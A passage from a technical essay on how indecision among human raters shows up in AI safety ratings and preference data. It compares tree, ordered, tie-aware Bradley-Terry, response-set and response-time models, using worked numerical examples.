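Neither Homan and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues fitted a tree. The natural choice is the two-node tree from the harm example, in which node 1 separates "unsure" from a verdict and node 2 separates "unsafe" from "safe". This tree and the ordered model make different predictions about when people answer "unsure" and who does so. The table shows the probability of "unsure" for two equally severe raters, Farah and Goran, on three conversations. The raters, conversations and numbers are all invented. The ordered model has thresholds of 1 and −1, so "unsure" is never the most likely answer, as in Niu and colleagues' analysis. In the tree, Farah gives a verdict 97% of the time and Goran 85% of the time, and the three conversations are equally hard to judge.

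| Harmfulness (logits) | Ordered model, Farah and Goran | Tree, Farah | Tree, Goran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−2) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Middling (0) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| High (2) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

In the ordered model, unsure answers are most common at middle levels of harm and rare at both ends. The tree can produce the same pattern if the conversations in the middle are also the hardest to judge, so a peak there would be consistent with both models. The ordered model would be less plausible if the rate of unsure answers were the same at every level of harm, or highest among the most harmful conversations.

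The ordered model also ties a rater's use of "unsure" to severity. Farah and Goran are equally severe, so it predicts the same rate of "unsure" answers for both. If Goran's severity were 2 instead of 0, his probabilities of answering "unsure" would be 0.01, 0.05 and 0.16, so he would give that answer mainly for the most harmful conversations. The tree model gives each rater a separate trait for readiness to commit, so severity does not determine how often a rater answers "unsure".

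For the kind of ordered model that Niu and colleagues used, both predictions follow from one equation. Subtracting the formula for the second step from the formula for the first removes the harmfulness of the conversation and the severity of the rater:

P(unsure)² / [P(safe) × P(unsafe)] = exp(τ₂ − τ₁)

The left-hand side must therefore be the same for every rater and every conversation, and in the invented example it is always 0.14. It can vary freely in the tree. For Goran, it is 0.12 for the middling conversation, where the two verdicts are equally likely, and 1.8 for a very harmful conversation with a logit of 4 at node 2.

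As with Raters A and B, an ordered model with separate thresholds for each rater could explain why Goran answers "unsure" more often than Farah, but not why he does so just as often when a conversation is clearly harmful. Comparing raters can therefore rule out an ordered model with shared thresholds, but ruling out one with separate thresholds also requires comparing conversations.

### Running the test on DICES

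DICES-350 suits this comparison because all 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, so differences in how often they answered "unsure" cannot come from having seen different material. Under Homan and colleagues' thresholds, even the most hesitant rater should have at most about 35 overall labels of "unsure". Chance could raise that count to the high 40s, but a count of 60 would be very hard to reconcile with the model. Counting each rater's "unsure" labels in the public data would test this prediction.

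An analyst could compare conversations using the experts' degrees of harm, which do not depend on the raters' answers. But the experts' "debatable" label is also ambiguous, because it may mean that a conversation is slightly harmful or that the experts could not decide. If raters answer "unsure" most often to debatable conversations, an ordered model could explain this by the conversations' middle position on the scale, while a tree model could explain it by their difficulty. The benign and extreme conversations are a better test, because an ordered model predicts few unsure answers at either end of the scale.

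The data are sufficient to estimate both nodes fairly well. With an unsure rate of 6%, the standard error would be about 0.23 logits for a rater's readiness to commit after 350 conversations, and about 0.41 logits for a conversation's difficulty with 104 raters. With five raters per conversation, which is a typical number, the standard error for difficulty would be 1.9 logits, too large to tell most conversations apart. A safety team with that many raters could still learn which of them tend to avoid a verdict, if each rates several hundred replies, but not which replies cause the hesitation.

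## Preference comparisons, ties and weak preferences

The DICES raters could answer "unsure", but most people who compare chatbot replies for training cannot. Liu, Ge and Zhu point out in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) that conventional preference datasets require raters to pick one reply as better, even when they are undecided.

### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives each reply a number, its reward, written r. To learn these numbers from people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

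P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The logit of choosing reply A over reply B is the difference in their rewards, r(A) − r(B). This is the Rasch formula with a second reply in place of the questionnaire item.

For each judgement, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen reply's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, which pushes the rewards of chosen replies up and those of rejected replies down. For one pair that many people have judged, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of votes, so 15 votes to 5 gives a gap of log 3, or 1.10.

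The formula has no term for the rater, so a gap of zero means only that the votes split evenly. Individual raters may have been unsure, or two equally large groups may have had firm, opposing preferences.

### Twenty judgements on each of two pairs

Suppose 20 people judge each of two pairs, on a form that does allow ties:

| | A better | Tie | B better | Reward gap from decided votes | Share who decided |
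|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pair 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reward gap is zero for both pairs, although four in five raters had no preference in pair 1 and every rater had one in pair 2. Without a tie option, the 16 undecided raters would have to choose a reply. If they chose at random, each reply would gain about 8 votes, and pair 1 would also end up at about 10 votes to 10. No later analysis of the votes could then distinguish the two pairs.

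Random choices also distort nonzero gaps. Suppose 12 people prefer A, 2 prefer B and 6 are undecided. The decided votes give a gap of log 6, or 1.79. If the undecided people choose at random and split evenly, the count becomes 15 to 5 and the gap falls to 1.10. The reward model then learns a weaker preference for A than the decided people showed.

Undecided raters may share a habit, such as picking the longer reply, which would be worse than choosing at random. If A was the longer reply in pair 1 and 12 of the 16 undecided raters chose it for that reason, the votes would be 14 to 6 for A. The reward model would then learn a gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer reply, although hardly any raters had expressed a preference for it.

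### Ties as a sign of a small reward gap

One remedy is to record ties and extend the formula to include them. Liu, Ge and Zhu use a version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A better) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + ν exp(r(B))]

P(B better) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + ν exp(r(A))]

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

The parameter ν is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. At ν = 1 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Rao and Kupper assumed a judge cannot perceive very small differences, so a difference below a threshold of log ν produces a tie. The logit of "A better" is the reward gap minus this threshold.

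Ties are therefore most likely when the gap is zero, where their probability is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). Reproducing the 16 ties in pair 1 requires a ν of 9, and reproducing the absence of ties in pair 2 requires a ν of 1, but the model has one ν for the whole dataset. The best compromise for these two pairs is 2.33, which predicts 8 ties in each. With that value, the chance of no ties in pair 2 is about 1 in 27,000.

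The formula also shows how much forced choices shrink the learned reward gap if undecided raters choose at random, as Liu and colleagues assume. With ν = 5 and a true gap of 2, a reward model trained on forced choices learns a gap of only 1.30. The gap shrinks by at most log[(1 + ν²) / 2ν], which is 0.96 for ν = 5, a large part of any modest gap.

Liu and colleagues used this result to correct training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an existing dataset without ties. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In a small language model, the correction raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 53.3% to 60.4% at ν = 5, the best value they tried. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons with the language model Llama 3 as the judge,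 and in 53.7% with Qwen2.

These gains may have little to do with ties. A ν of 5 implies that equally good replies tie two times in three, and that replies whose rewards differ by 3 still tie nearly one time in five. But when Liu and colleagues used the same two language models to find equally good pairs among the dataset's 160,000 or more, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, or about 2% at most. They also note that the correction resembles existing methods that add an offset to the reward gap, which can help for reasons unrelated to ties. They acknowledge that the main limitation is that no human labelled any of the ties.

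Developers commonly discard tied pairs. The developers of Llama 3, for example, dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO. Chen and colleagues tested whether tied pairs are worth keeping. In translation and summarisation, adding them to ordinary DPO made the results worse, but two versions of DPO with a formula for ties could use the same pairs without that loss. However, Chen and colleagues selected as ties the pairs with the smallest difference in an automatic quality score or in reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pairs that people judge to be tied also have small differences.

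Their second version of DPO uses a formula that Davidson published in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of P(A better) × P(B better). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, identifies Davidson's formula as the three-category case of the adjacent-categories model. This is the same kind of ordered model that Niu and colleagues fitted to DICES, with "tie" in the place of "unsure". It therefore has the same restriction:

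P(tie)² / [P(A better) × P(B better)] = constant

The ratio is 16² / (2 × 2) = 64 for pair 1 and 0 for pair 2, so a single constant cannot fit both.

Davidson's formula can also be drawn as a tree. The first node is whether the rater decides at all. Its probability depends only on the reward gap and the formula's single constant, with no separate parameters for the rater or the pair. The second node is an ordinary comparison, because among raters who decide, the odds of A against B follow the Bradley-Terry model.

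### A tree with its own parameters for indecision

The alternative is to give that first node parameters of its own. MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, suits this approach because its raters could call two replies tied, or call one slightly or significantly better. These five answers fit the tree for five-point agreement scales, which *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) also describes. With a single node for strength, the mapping matrix is:

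| Answer | Node 1: has a preference | Node 2: prefers A | Node 3: strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 0 | – | – |
| A slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A significantly better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B slightly better | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B significantly better | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For rater p and pair i, the three logits could be

node 1: θ₁ₚ − β₁ᵢ

node 2: r(A) − r(B)

node 3: θ₃ₚ − β₃ᵢ

Node 1 works as it does for harm ratings, except that readiness to prefer one reply replaces readiness to commit. Node 2 is the Bradley-Terry model, fitted only to raters who expressed a preference. At node 3, θ measures a rater's tendency to give strong answers.

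In the example, the tree estimates a reward gap of zero for both pairs and separately estimates that 20% of raters had a preference in pair 1 and nearly all had one in pair 2. The votes in pair 1 are weak evidence about the direction of preference, because the standard error of the reward gap is 1 logit with 4 decided votes, compared with 0.45 for the 20 decided votes in pair 2. In pair 1, a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 12% to 88% of decided raters favouring A.

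Estimating the extra parameters takes more ratings per pair than preference datasets usually contain. MultiPref has four raters per pair, so the standard error of a pair's β at node 1 is at least 1 logit. A developer could train a model to predict β from the text of the two replies, much as a reward model predicts r, which would pool information across thousands of pairs. Such pooling would be the only way to estimate β for pairs that only one person has judged.

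### Whether ties follow the gap

The case for the tree depends on whether raters declare ties for reasons other than a small difference in quality. Evidence from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, is mixed. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were concentrated between models that split the votes that picked a winner almost evenly, as the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas predict.

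Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were almost unrelated to the gap between the two models' overall ratings across 106,000 comparisons. Ties were only slightly rarer in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. Ties depended more on the user's request. They were 37% more likely for requests that GPT-4.1 had rated very easy, and 35% more likely for those it had rated highly objective. Leaving ties out when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system.

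Neither result tests the formulas directly, because both concern the gap between two models across many requests, whereas the formulas concern the gap between two replies. A strong model and a weak one will both answer "What is the capital of France?" correctly, so their replies are equally good even though the models' ratings are far apart. The effect of easy requests that Tang and colleagues found may therefore be due to small reward gaps after all.

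Votes that reject both replies can be separated more clearly from ties and from preferences between models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose one reply, call a tie, or answer that both replies were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%, while ties did not change. In 2024, "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month while the stronger model's share of the decided votes stayed flat.

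The rise also appeared when the same voter was followed on the same pair of models, at 2.30 points a month, so newcomers to the site do not explain it. However, voters were identified by network address, which several people can share. The proposed explanation is that a voter rejects both replies when the better one falls below a personal standard, and that this standard rose as AI improved. For example, a voter whose standard is 4 rejects two replies with qualities of 1 and 3, despite the clear difference between them. A formula in which the gap in quality determines how often people decline to choose cannot describe that voter.

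These results support separate parameters for declining to choose, but they do not show that people who decline are hesitant. Someone who clicks "both are bad" may be quite sure. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) lists several reasons for not choosing: the options are indistinguishable, neither is good enough, both are very attractive, or each is better in a different way. For example, if one reply is more accurate and the other is kinder, a rater may be unable to choose even though the replies differ greatly. A single tie option combines all these cases at node 1. Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button would let an analyst add a node for whether either reply was acceptable, but raters would still use the tie button both for replies that seem the same and for replies that are better in different ways.

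### Why raters who decide disagree

Pair 2 has the opposite problem, because everyone decided and the votes still split evenly. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of such splits by reading samples of pairs on which raters had favoured opposite replies. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
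| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two replies that refused in different ways, and in HelpSteer2 none did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most were matters of individual preference rather than mistakes. Assigning the categories takes some judgement. Three of the researchers labelled the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately on the full set of causes, with a kappa of 0.58 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

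If some raters prefer detailed replies and others prefer brief ones, a reward gap of zero is correct as an average but describes neither group. This difference in preferences also violates local independence at node 2, because a rater who picks the longer reply in one pair will tend to do so in the next. A term for each rater's length preference would capture this dependence, but a better estimate of readiness to decide would not.

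In practice, reward models do not even reach the average. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on majority votes and measured how strongly they favoured one reply. The average probability for the model's favoured reply was 0.79 on MultiPref pairs where raters largely agreed on a winner, and still 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Training on every individual vote reduced the tie figure to 0.58. Part of the excess over 0.5 is unavoidable because the measure always uses the reply the model favours, so small random errors count as preferences. But Skywork, a much larger published reward model, gave 0.84 for agreed winners and 0.76 for ties, a difference too small to be much use in recognising ties.

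Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give each reply a distribution of rewards instead of a single value, with a wide distribution for replies people disagree about. This improved the AUC for distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on by 0.16. The method addresses disagreement between people, but a wide distribution does not show whether any of them hesitated.

### Asking the same person twice

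An even split like pair 2's could mean that 10 people firmly preferred each reply, or that all 20 were wavering and happened to divide evenly. Asking the same people the same questions again would distinguish the two cases, because firm raters would repeat their choices, while raters who were choosing almost at random would change about half of theirs.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared replies to their own past ChatGPT requests, where one reply drew on stored information about them and the other did not. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers:

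| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The changes include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals, so the repeat rate expected from guessing is below 50%. About 18% of all judgements in the study were ties, so someone answering at random in those proportions would prefer the same reply again about 41% of the time. People repeated their slight preferences more often than that.

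The difference between slight and strong preferences is plausible but uncertain. It is only 1.4 standard errors, and that calculation treats the 75 judgements as independent although they came from ten people. The researchers nonetheless relied on this difference when they kept only the strong preferences for their main experiments, 291 of 821 judgements. A tree model would also use the other judgements, with weak preferences at node 2 and ties at node 1.

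A much larger study on a different subject also found that close choices are less stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with no option to abstain. They repeated six choices within and across sessions, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Answers were most stable when nearly all the facts favoured one patient.

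Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's other answers and used it to estimate how far apart that person would place the two patients. People's answers tended to be less stable when the estimated gap was small. This supports reading a small gap as indecision when the model describes one person, but not when it describes a crowd, because people with firm but opposing preferences also produce a small gap.

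### Preferences made up on the spot

An unstable answer may mean the person had no preference before the question. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two ideas from behavioural research. A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because the task requires one. A constructed preference is a preference that a person forms during the task from whatever seems relevant at that moment, so it can change when something else comes to mind.

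They applied these ideas to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same content differently by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the rating process and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a stock greeting as a non-attitude. In another case, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

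The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content offers any plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that every inconsistency over generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from these definitions. A person who gives inconsistent answers about a greeting could also have been careless, or have judged its tone on one day and its usefulness on another.

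A rater's judgement can also change with the wording of a prompt. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues identified prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Changes within one person are not necessarily random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

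Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models could treat all this as noise. They reply that an answer with no preference behind it should be discarded, while a constructed preference still carries some information and calls for better questions. A preference tree helps only if people without a preference choose "tie". Someone who has no opinion but clicks "A slightly better" is counted at node 1 as having decided.

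### Annotators who answer at random

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model that situation directly. In one version of their model, a hidden switch determines how the annotator handles each pair. When it is on, the annotator follows an ideal preference and picks A with probability p*. When it is off, the annotator picks either reply with probability one half. If φ is the probability that the switch is on, then

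P(picks A) = φp* + (1 − φ) / 2

This model resembles a two-node tree in which node 1 is whether the annotator engages with the question and node 2 is which response they prefer. In a preference tree, annotators who stop at node 1 answer "tie", so the analyst can see that they stopped. In this model, they pick A or B like everyone else. Because both paths can lead to the same answer, an analyst cannot recode a single vote into pseudo-items and has to infer φ from many votes.

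Votes on pairs with p* near 0.5 are useless for measuring an annotator's effort. If p* is 0.5, as it is for pairs like the two in the example, the formula gives 0.5 whatever φ is. If p* is 0.95, a fully committed annotator picks A 95% of the time and one with φ = 0.6 does so 77% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend checking annotators with "golden questions" that have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary ones. In their experiments with paid participants, these questions were better at revealing annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

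The model's φ is the same for every pair, as if node 1 had a rater parameter but no item parameter. This assumption suits an annotator who is lazy on every pair. A conscientious annotator who answers easy pairs carefully and guesses only on hard ones would pass every golden question, so the method would miss the guesses that come from hesitation. A second version of the model comes closer to capturing this hesitation by multiplying the reward gap by a commitment parameter between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a gap of 3 gives the better reply a 0.82 probability of being chosen instead of 0.95. Answers are then most random on close pairs, but this version also attributes every departure from the ideal to a lack of effort.

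### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

A rival approach ignores indecision and corrects how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from a trained reward model and predicts a rater's score for a reply as

score = slope × reward + offset

Each rater has a separate slope and offset. A rater with a high offset scores everything high, and for a rater with a steep slope, small differences in reward produce large differences in score. Like a mixed model, the method pulls each rater's values towards the average when data are scarce (shrinkage).

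On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points out of 100 when all raters shared one slope and offset. Giving each rater their own slope and offset reduced the error to 23.7 points without shrinkage and to 23.3 with it, a total reduction of 8.58%. On the PluriHarms ratings, the reduction was 9.66%. Separate offsets alone reduced the PRISM error by 7.46%, so the method mainly corrected for some people scoring higher than others. The method needs about five ratings per person to be worthwhile, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

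The correction does not improve predictions of which of two replies a person will prefer, because a rater who adds 10 points to every score or stretches the scale still ranks the same reply first. The proportion of pairs ordered correctly was 68.34% before and after the correction. On MultiPref, where raters compared replies instead of scoring them separately, Raj's forecasting formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to the ordered answer categories, which violate the formula's assumption that the variation is normally distributed.

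The slope is the method's closest measure of hesitation, but it is ambiguous. A shallow slope may come from a rater who is often unsure and keeps every score near 50, or from one who is sure of every judgement but dislikes extreme numbers.

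## Asking raters about their uncertainty or timing their answers

Most of the methods so far infer hesitation from patterns of answers that usually have other possible explanations. Ana wavered over one reply, but a tree can estimate only how often she avoids a verdict in general and how often other people avoid one on that reply. Researchers could instead ask her on the rating form whether more than one answer seemed right, or record how long she took. Either would provide a separate measurement for each rating.

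### Marking every reasonable answer

Developers increasingly use language models, known as judges, in place of human raters, and they choose a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this comparison often goes wrong because people gave their ratings by forced choice, which makes a rater pick one answer even if several seem reasonable. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one rater could consider more than one rating correct because the item lacks context or the instructions are vague. They propose collecting a response set instead, in which raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply.

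Suppose 100 people see the reply about household cleaners and the question "Is this reply harmful?", with only "yes" and "no" on the form. Sixty answer "yes". If people who find both answers reasonable pick one at random, any of these groups would produce that result:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice: "yes" | Response set includes "yes" |
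|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Group 2 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Group 3 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

Raters in group 1 are like Ben and Chloe, who disagree and are sure. Most raters in group 3 are like Ana. A developer who wants to hide any reply that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call harmful should leave the reply up if group 1 rated it and hide it if either of the other two groups did. With forced choice, the developer can't tell which group the raters match.

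Guerdan and colleagues connect the two formats with a table of probabilities, the forced-choice translation matrix, which gives the chance that a rater with a particular response set will pick each answer when only one is allowed. For a yes-or-no question it reduces to

P(answers "yes") = P(only "yes") + f × P(both)

where f is the probability that someone who finds both answers reasonable picks "yes". The votes supply one number, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes determine the response sets only if the form has a separate option for every possible response set. Adding "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, achieves this for a yes-or-no question. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so there the practical solution is to let people mark several boxes.

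Response sets also suit a tree model. Node 1 is whether the rater marked one answer or both, and node 2 is which answer they marked if they marked only one. Each response set then has a single path, as De Boeck and Partchev's method requires. In forced choice, two paths lead to "yes", the same problem Liu, Cai and colleagues faced with annotators who guess.

Raters may mark both answers without hesitating between them. One may notice that the question could refer to the reply or to the whole exchange, and be certain of the answer under each reading. Another may mark both answers about a drug dose because they lack the medical training to judge it. Distinguishing these raters from Ana would require a follow-up question on the form.

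### Choosing a judge from forced-choice ratings

A judge can look inaccurate just because it chooses differently from people when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose a judge's response sets exactly match those of group 2, but it answers "no" whenever both answers are reasonable. It will answer "yes" 45% of the time, so its majority label will be "no" while the human majority label is "yes". Comparing majority labels would count this as an error.

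Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as the relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity of text. They tested eight commercial language models as judges, sampling each model ten times per item in both formats. The judges differed widely in how they chose a single answer when both seemed reasonable. β is the probability that a rater who gave the negative answer in forced choice would also have marked the positive one as reasonable. In group 2 it is 15 out of 40, or 0.38. For summary fluency, estimates of β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

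They then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested how well each one decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property was. On a toxic-comment task, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Mistral Small was the best when measured against response sets, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse at matching people's filtering decisions.

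The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets in these comparisons by assuming a value of β for people and varying it over the range they had estimated for the judges. How much forced choice misleads developers in practice therefore depends on a value that nobody had measured for people in these tasks. The problem remains even if people never find two answers reasonable, because the judges still sometimes select both. With β set to 0 for people, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on one common measure of agreement for the fluency task, and choosing it added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

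The size of β also determines how much a developer gains from response sets. When β was no more than about 0.2 to 0.3, judges selected with a measure that compares the full distribution of forced-choice votes were nearly as good as those selected with response sets. Judges selected with majority labels were worse even when β was small.

For developers who already have forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both formats for a small subset, estimating β from it and using the estimate to correct the rest. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing the exact translation matrix. This test favours the correction because they built the human response sets with the same kind of matrix. An estimate from 100 pairs is also rough. If 40 of the 100 forced choices are "no" and β is 0.3, the estimate's standard error is about 0.07.

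The correction also can't recover hesitation over particular items, because it uses one β for the whole task:

share who find "yes" reasonable = share who answered "yes" + β × share who answered "no"

With a β of 0.3, the formula gives 72% for all three groups in the table, although the true figures are 60%, 75% and 100%. For a harmless greeting that everyone marked "no", it gives 30%. A single β may be good enough for ranking judges, but a developer who wants to know which replies puzzled people has to ask raters about individual replies.

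### Why a slow answer may signal indecision

Response times can be recorded without asking raters an extra question. The usual theory behind them is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for choices between two options. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better. The running total of evidence drifts towards the better option, and the person answers when it reaches the boundary for either option. If the options are nearly equal, the total takes longer to reach a boundary.

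Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the model to comparisons of AI outputs. If r is the reward gap between A and B and a is the distance to each boundary, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2ar)]

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, and the average time is a² when the gap is zero. Apart from the scale factor 2a, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a = 1, the formulas give:

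| Reward gap | Probability of choosing the better reply | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Response times are most useful for strong preferences. When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the probability of choosing the better reply rises by less than two percentage points, while the average time falls by almost a third. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times greatly slows this growth. Response times add little for telling a tie from a slight preference, because the average time falls only from 1.00 to 0.92.

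Answer times could in principle show whether an evenly split vote comes from raters who are each unsure or from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, which a single round of votes cannot show. If firm preferences correspond to gaps of 2 in either direction, the average time is 1.00 for the unsure raters and 0.48 for the divided ones. Individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.82 at a gap of zero, so a single slow answer is weak evidence of uncertainty. With 20 answers from each kind of group, the difference in average time is about 2.6 times its standard error.

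The analyst has to look at the times themselves to see this difference. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the reward gap as the average choice, coded +1 or −1, divided by the average time. An evenly split vote therefore gives zero, whatever the times. Their method assumes all raters share one reward function, so it does not address disagreement.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and uses response times to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters whose preferences differ. Votes alone can give the wrong direction for this average. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A with a gap of 2 and 60% prefer B with a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.2 in favour of A, but A receives only 46% of the votes. The raters who prefer A answer faster, and the method can use this difference in speed to correct the result,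 even if each person votes only once. A related theoretical result in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) is that models can adapt to unfamiliar kinds of rater using choices and response times together, but not always using choices alone.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated the average preference with and without response times, and compared each estimate with the average of separate estimates for each person. The angle between the estimate and that average was about 4 degrees with response times and 6 or 7 without (cosine similarities of about 0.998 and 0.993 to 0.994). The improvement is small, and the task involved comparing a few numbers, not reading long texts.

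### Reading speed, caution and inattention

The drift-diffusion formulas describe only the time spent deciding, but measured response times also include reading. At 240 words a minute, two replies of 300 words each take two and a half minutes to read, and someone who reads 10% more slowly needs about 17 seconds more. A few seconds of hesitation would be hard to detect among such differences. Sawarni and colleagues point out that researchers often treat this non-decision time as constant when people compare images, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

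Cautious people also answer slowly. The model represents caution as a wider boundary. With a = 1.5, a rater with a gap of 2 takes 0.75 on average, about as long as a rater with a = 1 and a gap of only 1, even though the cautious rater has the stronger preference and chooses more consistently. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same boundary, but acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

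Inattention can make response times too long, as when a rater stops to answer the phone and so looks hesitant, or too short, as when a rater clicks without reading and so looks very sure. Times that are too short are especially damaging in Echenique and colleagues' method, which multiplies each vote by a weight that depends on how long the vote took. With a boundary of 1, a vote that takes 0.5 gets a weight of 1 and a vote that takes 0.1 gets a weight of 9. Careless raters could therefore dominate the average unless the analyst first removes implausibly fast answers.

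### Adding times to a tree

Cao and Calcagnì fit a three-node tree to the ratings alone. They use response times only afterwards, through the parameter ω, which makes an answer fuzzier if it took longer than the question's median time. They justify this with earlier findings that people take longest over answers near the middle of a scale.

Comparing times within each question removes the effect of the question's length, but not of a person's reading speed. Someone slower than 80% of respondents on every question always gets an ω of 0.7, and so a fuzzier result, whether or not they hesitated. Cao and Calcagnì also removed answers whose times were more than two standard deviations from the mean. This excludes interruptions, but it may also exclude the answers people hesitated over most.

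Including response times made almost no difference to their results. They averaged each person's 14 fuzzy numbers into one depression score and predicted it from emotional stability, religiousness and university education. The model's fit, on an index similar to the share of variance explained, was 0.304 with the times and 0.306 without them. This is a weak test of whether times measure hesitation, since there is little reason to expect hesitant answers to make depression easier to predict. Averaging also discarded information about which questions made people hesitate.

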